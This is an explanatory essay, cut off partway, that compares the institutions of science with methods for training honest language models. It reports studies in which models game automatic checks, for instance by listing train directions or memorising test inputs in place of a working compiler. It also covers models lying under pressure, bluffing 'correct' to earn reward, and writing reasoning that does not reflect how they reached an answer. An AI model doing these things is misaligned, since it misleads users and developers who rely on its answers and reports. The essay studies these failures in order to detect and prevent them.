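# What the Institutions of Science Suggest About Training Honest AI

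## What made science reliable, and how models are trained to be honest

The institutions of science are the rules and customs under which researchers publish findings, repeat each other's experiments, criticize each other's arguments and give credit for discoveries. Sociologists and philosophers have long tried to explain how these institutions help scientists, who are about as fallible and ambitious as other people, together build a body of knowledge more reliable than any one scientist.

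A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to answer questions through training that makes some outputs more likely and others less. AI developers want the answers to be true, and they want the model to report what it believes even when another answer would please the reader more. They can check many answers against known facts, but not all, and they can check fewer as models take on harder work. Scientists have had the same problem for centuries, which is why some AI researchers look to science for methods. Whether those methods would work for AI depends on what they did in science and on what training does to a model.

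### Merton's four norms

The American sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), described four norms to which scientists hold each other.

Universalism means that a claim is judged by impersonal standards, regardless of who makes it. Merton, writing during the Nazi period, gave the example of the Haber process for making ammonia. Its inventor came from a Jewish family, but no Nuremberg decree could stop the chemistry from working. The same norm opens scientific careers to anyone with talent. When the Royal Society hesitated to admit John Graunt, a tradesman who did early work on population statistics, Charles II told its members to admit any more such tradesmen they could find.

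Merton used "communism" to mean that scientific findings belong to everyone. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, but neither he nor his heirs ever had a right to control its use. Secrecy breaks this norm even when nobody profits from it. Henry Cavendish drew admiration for his talent and some disapproval for keeping important discoveries to himself.

Merton thought scientists had the usual mixture of motives, and that a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives" set them apart. His term "disinterestedness" refers to this control, not to selflessness. For example, a chemist who would like to report a better yield than she got knows that her rivals may run the same reaction.

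Organized skepticism means withholding belief until the evidence is in and treating no claim as too sacred to examine. Advocates of cold fusion, for example, were convinced they had produced it, but most scientists rejected the claim after other laboratories tried to produce it and failed.

Merton thought the reward system in science supported these norms, so that a scientist's conscience and self-interest mostly favored the same behavior. When a scientist gives a finding away, the only property he keeps is recognition, so disputes over who was first, such as Newton's with Leibniz over the calculus, are normal. Recognition comes only with publication, so scientists who want credit have a reason to share their findings. Other experts can then test those findings, so scientists who want credit also have a reason not to cheat.

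Merton also expected the temptation to evade the norms to return where scientists come to deal mainly with laymen. Scientists answer mainly to other experts, while doctors and lawyers serve clients who cannot judge their work. This is a concern for AI because most people who ask a chatbot a question are laymen on the subject.

### Rival explanations

Merton attributed scientists' honesty to policing by their peers and to norms they absorb so deeply that breaking them hurts. He offered little evidence, taking a "virtual absence of fraud" for granted without counting cases. The sociologist Ian Mitroff, who studied scientists working on the Apollo moon missions, later described a counter-norm for each of Merton's four norms, including secrecy to protect a claim to be first and stubborn loyalty to one's theory.

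The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1988 that incentives alone are enough to make science reliable. Scientists want credit, and they get it when others use their results. Anyone who builds on a bad result suffers for it, so scientists have a selfish reason to look for errors in the work they rely on. Those who cheat risk losing the reputation that brings them grants and collaborators. If Hull is right, scientists who cared only about their careers could produce the same knowledge as scientists who cared about the truth. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens turned related ideas about credit into mathematical models.

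The weak point is detecting cheating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), twelve years passed before anyone debunked Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Unless scientists are likely to be caught, the hope of credit gives them as much reason to cheat as to do the work. Scientists take most results on trust and repeat each other's experiments much less often than people commonly think.

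Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from a different trouble, which is that honest scientists with good data can still agree on something false. Data alone do not settle a theory. A set of figures may show that two things occur together, while the hypothesis is that one causes the other, and only some background assumption gets the reader across. If everyone in the field makes the same assumption, it may never come up for discussion. Longino's remedy is criticism from people with other points of view, and she sets four conditions for it:

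- The community has recognized forums where critics can attack evidence, methods and assumptions.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissenters is not enough.
- It has public standards to which both sides can appeal.
- Intellectual authority is equal enough that agreement comes from argument and not from power or exclusion. (She does not mean that everyone deserves equal authority on every question.)

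These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different errors. Norms and incentives affect whether a scientist reports what she found, while Longino's conditions affect whether a whole community is honestly mistaken. A language model can make both kinds of error, by misreporting what it believes or by sincerely repeating a mistake that is common in its training text.

The evidence about what caused science to become reliable is thin, because there is no control group of sciences that lacked these institutions and were otherwise the same. History offers some variation. *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), so much successful science came before a practice that many people now consider central to the system. In *Can economic approaches to science do away with epistemic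 virtue?*, Duygu Uygun Tunc and Duncan Pritchard criticize defenders of the incentive account for looking only at science at its most successful. The same competition for credit operates in fields where many published findings have failed to replicate.

Mathematical models fill part of the gap, but their results can be fragile. Kevin Zollman modeled scientific communities as networks and found that sparsely connected ones were the most likely to settle on the correct hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarita Rosenstock, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner then showed that this effect disappears when the network has more scientists or the rival hypotheses differ more. So the case for any single institution consists of a plausible mechanism and some suggestive history, which is enough to justify trying the mechanism elsewhere but not enough to expect it to work.

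### How training works: one medical question

Suppose a healthy 65-year-old man asks a chatbot whether he should start taking low-dose aspirin daily to prevent a first heart attack. Many doctors used to say yes. Current American guidance is against starting at that age, because the risk of bleeding cancels the benefit.

The model being trained is called the policy. It takes in a question and assigns a probability to every possible answer. It has already learned from an enormous amount of text, which contains both the old advice and the new. In each round of training, the policy produces several answers to each question in a new batch, and a judge gives each answer a score, called its reward. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

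In training from human feedback, the judges are people, called raters, who compare pairs of answers. Developers usually train a second model on the raters' choices so that it can score far more answers than people could read. In AI feedback, the judge is a model, which often follows written instructions. With a verifiable reward, an automatic check replaces the judge. For example, if the question comes from a medical exam, a short program can compare the policy's choice with the answer key. This requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the policy and the judge.

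All of these measure what the developers want with some error. The reward for an answer is r = c + e, where c is the score the answer deserves and e is the measurement error. Training increases r, whether the increase comes from c or from e. If a rater remembers the old advice, e is positive for "yes, start the aspirin", and the policy learns to give that answer. If an AI judge favors answers with references but never opens the references, the policy can learn to invent them. Raising the reward by exploiting measurement errors, without doing the task any better, is called reward hacking. It requires no bad intention, because answers that exploit the error score well and so become more common. An answer key makes e much smaller, but it checks only the final choice and not the explanation.

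### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

An answer is truthful if what it says is true. It is honest if it states what the model believes, with the confidence the model has, and creates no false impression. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which can only be judged over many answers. For example, about 80 percent of the claims that a calibrated model makes with 80 percent confidence are correct.

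*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the philosophical difficulty over whether a model believes anything by treating a belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to answer otherwise. A lie is then a statement that conflicts with this belief and that the model makes so that someone will accept it as true.

The aspirin question shows that accuracy, honesty and calibration do not always occur together. A model that learned only the old advice and answers "yes, start" is honest but wrong. If the man mentions that he hates pills and the same model tells him, to please him, that he does not need the aspirin, its answer is true but dishonest, because it still believes the old advice. Another model might correctly and sincerely answer "no" with 99 percent confidence. If it is that confident in all its medical answers and one in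 five is wrong, its confidence does not help the man judge how far to rely on the answer.

A model can be calibrated and still be dishonest. Suppose aspirin would help three in ten patients, and a model could predict which ones. If it answered "30 percent" for every patient, it would be perfectly calibrated but would be withholding information it had.

True statements can also create false impressions. "Aspirin lowers the risk of a heart attack" may be true and sincere, but it can mislead a man who isn't told that aspirin can also cause bleeding. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, rules out such selective emphasis, along with misleading framing and technically true statements that deceive. It applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so a model that plays a role or writes a persuasive essay at the user's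 request is not lying.

Measurements also show the difference between honesty and accuracy. Ren and colleagues gave thirty models a prompt with a reason to misstate some fact, then asked neutral questions about the same fact to establish what each model believed, and compared the answers. The ten models they list lied between 27 and 63 percent of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 and have since been replaced, so the figures should not be taken to describe current ones. But a developer who tests only for correct answers can still mistake a better-informed model for a more honest one.

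The definitions still leave room for dispute. Some of the benchmark's prompts call for text that would deceive a third party, such as a misleading press statement, and the benchmark scores that text as a lie. Anthropic would treat much of that as a question of harm. The benchmark also counts only outright falsehoods, so it would miss the case of the man who never heard about bleeding.

### Incentives for people, selection of dispositions

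Scientific institutions deal with adults whose characters are largely formed. Journals and prize committees change a chemist's incentives, and she can respond without becoming a different person. Training an AI model, however, changes its dispositions. A reward in training is closer to selective breeding than to a salary, because it strengthens whatever tendencies produced the high-scoring answer, including tendencies that no developer had in mind.

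The contrast is one of degree. An apprenticeship in science also shapes character, which was half of Merton's point, and competition for jobs and publications can spread bad methods through a field by something like natural selection. A capable model that recognizes when it is in training might, like an employee, give the judge what the judge looks for and behave differently elsewhere. But the difference is still very large, and it has both advantages and disadvantages.

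Developers can try to train the disposition to be honest directly, which no academy of sciences could do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one such method. The model first answers prompts under a brief instruction to be honest. The researchers then remove the instruction and train the model to give the same answers when the prompt presses it to say something else, concentrating on prompts where it gives way. Earlier experiments had found that such an instruction alone raised honesty under pressure by about 9 to 12 percentage points, and the training tries to build that effect into the model. The best idea from human researchers and the best from automated ones were both based on this approach. However, the model is trained on its own answers, so the method can teach it to stand by its beliefs but cannot make them more accurate, and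 the model with the old advice about aspirin would hold to that advice more firmly.

One problem is that a reward may not distinguish truth-seeking from credit-seeking. Hull's argument implies that the two look the same from outside. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard reply that this is true only in favorable conditions. They imagine one scientist who chooses methods without regard to credit and another who cares only about credit. In a field with sound methods and effective checks, the two may well write similar papers. When the checks are weak, the credit-seeker cuts corners as soon as doing so earns more credit.

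The same goes for two policies, one that reports what it believes and one that produces whatever the judge will accept. Where the judge is right and the honest policy's beliefs are true, both earn the same reward, so training on those cases doesn't favor the honest policy. The judge-pleasing policy earns more where the judge is wrong. Uygun Tunc and Pritchard conclude that science needs a good number of people who care about truth apart from any reward, because somebody has to notice when the rules no longer serve their purpose and fix them. In training, that job belongs to the developers, who choose the judge and have to find out when the policy has learned the judge's mistakes.

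### Five questions

Whether an institution of science has a useful counterpart in training comes down to five questions.

1. Which error did it catch in science? A referee may spot a bad inference and still have no means of spotting invented data.
2. By what steps did it catch the error? "Science corrects itself" is too vague to build. Somebody repeated a measurement, got a different number, and persuaded others to take the difference seriously.
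3. Which conditions did those steps need? Hull's incentives need a real chance of detection, and Longino's critics need assumptions that differ from those of the people they criticize.
4. Does training have those conditions, or a substitute for them? Petter Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that operators can copy or replace AI agents, which weakens reputation, and that agents which look separate may share a model and its systematic errors.
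5. What experiment would show that it works?

AI allows controlled experiments that the history of science does not. In human societies, Törnberg observes, rules vary together with people, resources and histories, so the effect of any one rule is hard to isolate. With AI agents, researchers can set up matched populations that have the same models and tasks, and change a single rule. His paper is a proposal and reports no such comparison. It also concerns agents that have already been trained and now work under different rules. To test a training mechanism, developers would train two copies of the same starting model, one with the mechanism and one without, then ask each one questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge used in training did not.

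## Public witnessing and answers that can be checked

Most scientists never see the experiments they rely on, so they need some reason to believe the reports. In England in the 1650s, they often had only the reporter's word. Alchemists worked in private and wrote obscurely about their work. Robert Boyle, a rich experimenter who helped found the Royal Society of London in 1660, wanted results to be public, meaning that other people could vouch for them. Developers who want truthful models face a similar problem, because someone other than the model has to check its claims.

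### How Boyle made facts public

Boyle's most famous apparatus was an air-pump, which Robert Hooke largely built for him in 1659. A glass globe holding about thirty quarts sat above a brass cylinder with a piston. The operator drew the piston down, let air pass from the globe into the cylinder, closed the connection and pushed that air out. After many strokes, the globe held so little air that Boyle could watch how a barometer or a mouse behaved in a near vacuum. The pump was hard to keep airtight. Boyle sealed it with pitch and salad oil, as Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer describe in *Seeing and Believing* (1985), and he had a recipe for mending cracked glass with quicklime and cheese scrapings.

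Boyle did not yet count something as a fact if only one man had seen it. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance* (1984), quotes Boyle's comparison with a murder trial, where one witness was not enough to convict but two usually were, even if the second was no more credible than the first. So Boyle looked for ways to multiply witnesses. The Royal Society had the pump carried into its ordinary meeting rooms for experiments. Hooke drew up a procedure in which some of those present would sign a register of each experiment. Boyle's published account of the experiment he cared about most named its witnesses, the mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren.

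The Society expected witnesses to decide together what had happened, so that one man's mistake in observing would not enter the record. Lorenzo Magalotti, who came from Florence in 1668, wrote that he got as far as the door and left because he had heard that visitors had to give opinions rather than just watch.

Boyle also published instructions, often as letters to young relatives, so that readers could repeat the experiments at home, but hardly any did. Shapin could trace only six or seven air-pumps in the decade after the pump's invention, and two or three of those were Boyle's own. Seven years after the first trials, Boyle had heard "but of one or two engines" that worked and of one or two new experiments. By the mid-1670s he expected that nobody, himself included, would ever re-examine many of his results.

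Most readers would therefore only read about the experiments, and Boyle wrote for them. Shapin uses the term "virtual witnessing" for this technique of reporting a trial in such detail that readers can picture it and feel little need to attend or repeat it. Boyle's engravings showed a particular pump, including its shadows, and a dead mouse in the globe. He reported leaks and failed trials, which helped beginners and also suggested that he was not hiding inconvenient results. He visibly separated what had happened from his interpretation of it, stating the facts confidently and qualifying his interpretations with "perhaps" and "it is not improbable". AI developers now want something close to this when they ask for calibrated answers.

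Witnessing thus stood in for much of the replication that never took place. It could catch a man who invented a result or saw what he hoped to see, but it was much less effective at catching a fault in the apparatus, since everyone in the room watched the same pump. When Christiaan Huygens, working with his own pump in The Hague, got a result that clashed with Boyle's explanations, Boyle questioned the pump's seal rather than Huygens's reasoning.

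### Hobbes's objections

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the whole programme in a 1661 dialogue. Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, which includes the chapter on the pump, sets out his case. If the Society met in public, Hobbes asked, why did only about fifty men attend? He made the Society's spokesman in the dialogue concede that the place was not public, and concluded that it had a master who decided who came in. He also asked whether the members all saw each phenomenon at the same moment. If they did not, he argued, believing them was no different from believing any other testimony.

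Hobbes had a point about access. Shapin writes in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England* that the overwhelming majority of known experimental trials took place in private homes. A rule the Society drafted in 1663 required non-members to leave once the president took the chair, except for barons, privy councillors and eminent foreigners. Elsewhere, people usually gained entry by being a gentleman or knowing one, and rank also affected whose testimony counted.

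Hobbes's objection about causes is more fundamental. When the operator turned the tap of the evacuated pump, everyone heard a noise, which Boyle's side took for air rushing into the empty cylinder. Hobbes thought that air could be fine enough to slip past the piston, so the cylinder had never been empty and the noise came from air inside colliding with air outside. Fifty signatures in the register would establish that there was a noise, but not what caused it. In *Natural Philosophy, Geometry, and Deduction in the Hobbes-Boyle Debate*, Marcus Adams argues against Shapin and Schaffer that Hobbes was not dismissing experiment here. On Adams's reading, Hobbes accepted that experience could establish *that* something happens, but wanted geometry, in which he included the principles of motion, to explain *why*.

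Boyle conceded some of this. He compared nature to a clock, whose hands anyone can read without knowing the mechanism behind them. He thought people could agree on the facts while disagreeing politely about the mechanism, whereas Hobbes thought that an inquiry without causes was not philosophy. Later physics supported Boyle's view of the air. But Hobbes was right that witnesses can vouch for an outcome without establishing which of several possible processes produced it.

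### Answers that a program can check

Boyle once preferred the effects of water pressure on lifeless objects to divers' reports as evidence, because objects "are not capable of giving us partial informations". Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same idea, since flattery and fine style have no effect on an automatic check. It has become the main way of training models to reason through mathematics and programming problems.

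Proof checkers such as Lean are the strictest case. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Readers don't have to trust the author or even follow the argument, but they still have to read the theorem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that the formal statement may not match the informal claim. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. "For all natural numbers a and b, a − b is at least 0" is therefore a theorem in Lean, and a valid proof of it would mislead a reader who assumed ordinary subtraction.

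Most checks are much less complete than that. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checking program tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for the trains in the description. A model could pass by listing each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on) without finding any rule. Some GPT-5 answers wrote such a list in the syntax of a rule.

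To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after renaming, but a list of names does not. Models trained with verifiable rewards (the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3) produced these lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, never did. GPT-5-mini produced more lists as its reasoning effort increased, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

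These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one starting model, changing only the check. With the original check, the reward increasingly exceeded the score on renamed trains, but the gap stayed near zero when the check included renaming. The result comes from a single kind of puzzle, but it clearly shows that the original check caused the behaviour and that a better check prevented it.

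Software is harder to check completely. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents thirty tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and a hidden test would use both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. One agent, instead of writing a working compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

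Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since parts that do not fit together can also result from incompetence. But a developer who sees only passed tests cannot tell the two apart.

It is unclear whether better models will fix this. In the same experiments, stronger models had smaller gaps. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found less reward hacking in later Anthropic reasoning models, but warned that the hacking might only have moved to harder problems. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) offers some support for that concern, since it found that frontier coding models tended to obtain the answers to hard tasks instead of working them out.

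### Claims that no test can confirm

A test can show that a program is wrong, but passing it shows only that the test found no fault. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point about many kinds of automatic check. This limit matters for honesty as well as accuracy, because a developer who wants the model to say "this program is correct" when that is true will have to reward some claims that nobody has confirmed.

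In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. Suppose the model sees a short function that should compute terms of an arithmetic progression. With a first term of 1 and steps of 2, the fifth term is 9, but this function returns 7. The model can answer "buggy" and supply those inputs so that a program can confirm the bug, or it can answer "correct" and supply nothing.

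Let b be the reward for saying "correct", r the reward for a counterexample that works, and p the chance that the model's counterexample does work. On a buggy function, the bluff always earns b, and the honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should therefore win when

pr / b > 1.

If p is 0.7 and b is 1, r has to be more than about 1.43. The rule did well in small models on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, which means the model answered honestly in at most a fifth of the cases where it could have bluffed.

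The full condition is closer to pr / b > 1 + κ. The extra term κ comes from bug-free functions, for which "correct" is the right answer. Each time training reinforces that answer, the model also becomes a little more likely to give it for buggy functions. This effect is strong at first and fades as the model's answers on bug-free functions settle, so in runs just above the threshold, the model became less honest before it recovered.

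Meanwhile, p increases with practice as long as the model still attempts counterexamples, so a run that starts slightly below the threshold can rise above it before bluffing displaces these attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this by replacing the check with a lottery that initially gave the same average reward. Under the lottery, better counterexamples earned no extra reward, and every run below the threshold collapsed.

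Raising r alone does not solve the problem. When pr was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the logic puzzles, starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model had improved worked better. At a final ratio of 0.92, three models trained this way stayed at least 67 percent honest. Models trained at that ratio throughout fell to between 4 and 15 percent honest and finished no higher than 47 percent.

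Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity, to tell true conclusions from false ones in the logic puzzles. The probe still worked after the model's honesty had collapsed. The model had kept the information but stopped reporting it, so by the definitions used here, this was a failure of honesty rather than knowledge.

With the puzzles, unlike with code, the researchers could also avoid the problem by rewarding only proofs, because either possible answer can come with one. Runs under that reward stayed between 90 and 99.5 percent honest.

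### Checking the checker

A developer who watches the reward during training may not notice any of this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that developers generally can't detect the wrong answers that the check accepts from what they observe in training, so somebody has to audit a sample of answers by other means. In the paper's experiments, feeding even partial audits back into training reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

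Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, place the problem outside mathematics and code, where the check is a rubric or another model and nobody has measured how far it departs from the real goal. They treat checks within mathematics and code as exact, which is fair for a proof checker but too generous for other checks in those fields. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) planted realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics and code and found that simple search methods exploited them to get high reward for wrong outputs. It recommends testing a checker with many odd inputs before training begins, when no model has yet learned its bugs.

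Hobbes's question about causes remains even with a perfect answer key. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that when a model reached the right answer on problems it had rarely solved at the start, its reasoning often contained serious mistakes, and training did not fix this. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers almost never came from invalid reasoning on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. When models had to pick the better of two responses, however, they often chose correctly but gave bad reasons.

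The number of possible answers explains much of the difference. A model that reasons badly has an even chance of picking the better of two responses, but perhaps one chance in a thousand of hitting a three-digit number. Hard problems are an exception, because a model that cannot solve them may still have learned shortcuts that get close to the answer. A right answer is decent evidence of sound reasoning when guesses and shortcuts rarely succeed, but poor evidence on a yes-or-no question.

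### Solutions that a weaker model can check

People can often follow a good solution to a problem they could not have solved. A prover-verifier game is meant to train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can judge.

1. The prover receives a problem and one of two roles. In the helpful role it should reach the right answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it should convince the verifier of a wrong answer.
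2. The verifier reads the solution and estimates the probability that it is correct.
3. Using an answer key, the developers train the verifier to give high estimates to correct solutions and low ones to incorrect solutions.
4. They train the prover to earn high estimates while keeping to its role, and then start another round.

The game is at equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing what it does. In the ideal case, the verifier then accepts every correct solution that the helpful prover writes (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that anyone could write (soundness). Unlike the fellows of the Royal Society, the verifier can train on a steady supply of forgeries, which the prover writes in its sneaky role.

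In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues tried the game on grade-school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues report that human raters under time pressure found the resulting solutions easier to check. But the model solved only 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. It probably arose because one model had to learn both to solve problems and to make its solutions easy to check, and a method it could carry out but not explain simply would have received less reward.

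In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver to get answers right, then stop training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that the verifier can check it. The translator earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator sees the true answer and argues for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is both complete and sound.

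In their experiment, the solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9 percent right. A single prover, trained by a method like Kirchner's, got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee admit that this figure may be unfairly low because they did not let the single prover reason before it wrote its proof. They also used small, old models and had no people check the translations. They have shown that translation can preserve accuracy, but not that it makes a strong model's work easier for people to follow.

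The theorem's guarantee is also stronger than training can achieve, because soundness covers every possible wrong solution, while the verifier is trained only on those the sneaky translator finds. Training requires an answer key, so for questions without one, the developers have to hope that the verifier's skill transfers.

The translator writes a new argument for the solver's conclusion, which need not resemble how the solver reached it. The reader can check this argument, but it isn't an account of the solver's process. If the solver is wrong, a translator that does its job has to argue for the wrong answer, and only the verifier can catch the error. In their experiments, Kim and Lee penalized especially convincing translations of wrong answers.

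Zhang and colleagues argue that checking part of an answer can be enough. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule satisfies all fifty requirements about speakers and rooms, but one of them fails. An organizer who picks ten at random and compares them with the records will find the conflict one time in five. Checking more requirements improves the odds, whatever the model says to defend the schedule. The organizer or a random draw should determine what to inspect, because a model that chose could avoid the conflict. People also make mistakes when they check, so each extra check adds a chance of rejecting a good schedule. The method suits claims that break into many small parts, preferably ones where an error would show up in several of them. It is much less likely to catch a single subtly bad step in a long argument.

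### Reasoning that the reader takes on trust

Often a reader cannot check any part of an answer and has only the model's account of how it reached it. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. This looks like one of Boyle's reports, with steps in order and false starts included, and readers tend to treat it as a record of what happened.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran two tests on a model's written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer was settled before the reasoning began, the reasoning had done little to produce it. They also gave the reasoning, with the final answer removed, to another model to see whether it reached the same answer with and without the question.

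One study trained a small model on forty kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of the forty the reasoning came to matter less to the answer, and on 17 an outside reader was less able to reach the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than fifty points. On the tasks that scored worst, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, which suggests that those puzzles did not require written reasoning.

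That makes the finding less alarming than it sounds. A person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can still write out the correct addition. Such reasoning misleads when somebody reads it as evidence of how the answer was reached, for instance to check whether a model was exploiting a faulty test. Yu and colleagues also largely fixed the problem, either by training on a few good examples of reasoning first or by adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and suffices for a reader. The added reward did not reduce accuracy. The models had at most seven billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

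Other papers make the same general point. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a growing literature reporting that models can answer correctly even when their stated reasoning is poor or unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models' explanations omitted the factors that had biased their answers. They also cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept convincing errors.

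The comparison with Boyle is least favourable to AI here. His details had some value as evidence because they were risky to invent. Wallis, Wren or one of the few other owners of an air pump could have contradicted them. A language model can easily produce any amount of circumstantial detail, and there is no other witness who could contradict it.

Citations are more promising, because they refer to sources outside the model. Boyle wanted writers to cite other authors "not as 'judges, but as witnesses'", for facts they could attest and not for their authority. If a model answers the question about aspirin by citing a medical guideline, a program can check that the guideline exists, and a second model can check that it contains the advice. Some existing tools do something similar by splitting a text into single factual claims and comparing each with a reference source. Such checks would catch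 the invented references that an inattentive judge rewards, but they would not show that the guideline is right, or that the model consulted it before arriving at an answer.

### What carries over from witnessing

Boyle's practice was useful because it exposed a claim to evidence its author did not control. Training can do the same, and in one respect do better, since a program can check millions of answers and anyone with a computer can rerun it. The case for this is strongest where an answer can include its own proof, such as in formal mathematics, a counterexample to a claim, a calculation, or a question about whether a document contains a passage. For these questions, developers should reward the proof and, wherever they can, give no reward for a claim without one.

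The case is weaker but still good for large programs and long arguments. Tests catch only some of the errors in them, so developers also need tests that the model never sees and audits that do not depend on the reward. Prover-verifier games might extend checking to solutions that people find hard to follow, but the evidence so far comes from school mathematics.

Virtual witnessing should not carry over to training AI. A vivid account of a model's reasoning is no reason to believe the model, and a judge who rewards vividness will train the model to produce more of it. Checking also helps little with forecasts, disputed causes or advice that depends on weighing one person's circumstances. A program can grade the exam version of the aspirin question, and another model can look up the guideline, but nobody has an answer key for whether this particular man should follow it, given his risk of bleeding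 and his dread of a heart attack.

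## Replication and the problem of shared errors

When nobody has an answer key, one way to test a claim is to repeat the work and see whether the result is the same. Scientists call this direct replication, which *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) defines as an experiment that copies the original in every factor supposed to cause the effect. Boyle hoped others would replicate his experiments, but they rarely did. Repetition is very easy with language models. Developers can ask one model the same question a thousand times, or ask a dozen models from different companies, and reward the majority answer. Whether this makes a model more truthful depends on why the answers agree.

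### What a second experiment can reveal

Suppose a psychologist reports that people who chew gum remember more words. If she got this result by luck, a second team is unlikely to repeat it. At the usual statistical threshold, about one in twenty studies of a useless treatment finds an effect, and half of those effects are in the favorable direction, so the second team has only about one chance in forty of getting the same false result. She may also have tried ten versions of the experiment and published the one that worked, but a team that repeats only the published version can't choose among ten results. If she made up her data, another team's results are unlikely to match it.

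A researcher who repeats her own experiment rules out far fewer errors than an independent researcher would. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, people were better at remembering words that they would practice only after the memory test. Two editors and four reviewers evaluated the paper before a leading journal published it. Critics suspected selective analysis, partly because the results were close to the threshold for statistical significance, but Romero notes that this is hard to confirm and that the same suspicion applies to much of experimental psychology. Bem's nine experiments cannot settle whether the effect is real, because the same habit of analysis could have produced a false result in all of them.

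A different team may still share a source of error with the first. If both teams buy thermometers from the same faulty batch, they will agree on the wrong temperature. A faulty questionnaire or a confounding factor can have the same effect. If people who take a certain vitamin also exercise more, every survey that ignores exercise will find that the vitamin makes people healthier.

### How often findings replicate

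Scientists get little credit for repeating other people's work, so much of the evidence on how often findings replicate comes from organized projects. The best-known project repeated 100 psychology studies and reported its results in 2015. According to Romero, about 39 percent of the findings replicated, and the effects were systematically smaller than in the original studies. The biotechnology company Amgen wanted to turn promising findings into drugs, so in the late 2000s its scientists tried to repeat the findings of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research. They contacted the original researchers to work under their supervision, and succeeded with 11 percent of the papers. Amgen picked papers that mattered to the field, so this isn't an estimate for cancer research in general.

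The current replication figures for the social sciences come from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They used the original materials where they could, had other researchers review each plan in advance, and chose samples large enough that the median replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

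About half of the papers (49.3 percent) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the original pattern. Another 40.4 percent showed no significant effect, and 9.7 percent showed a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

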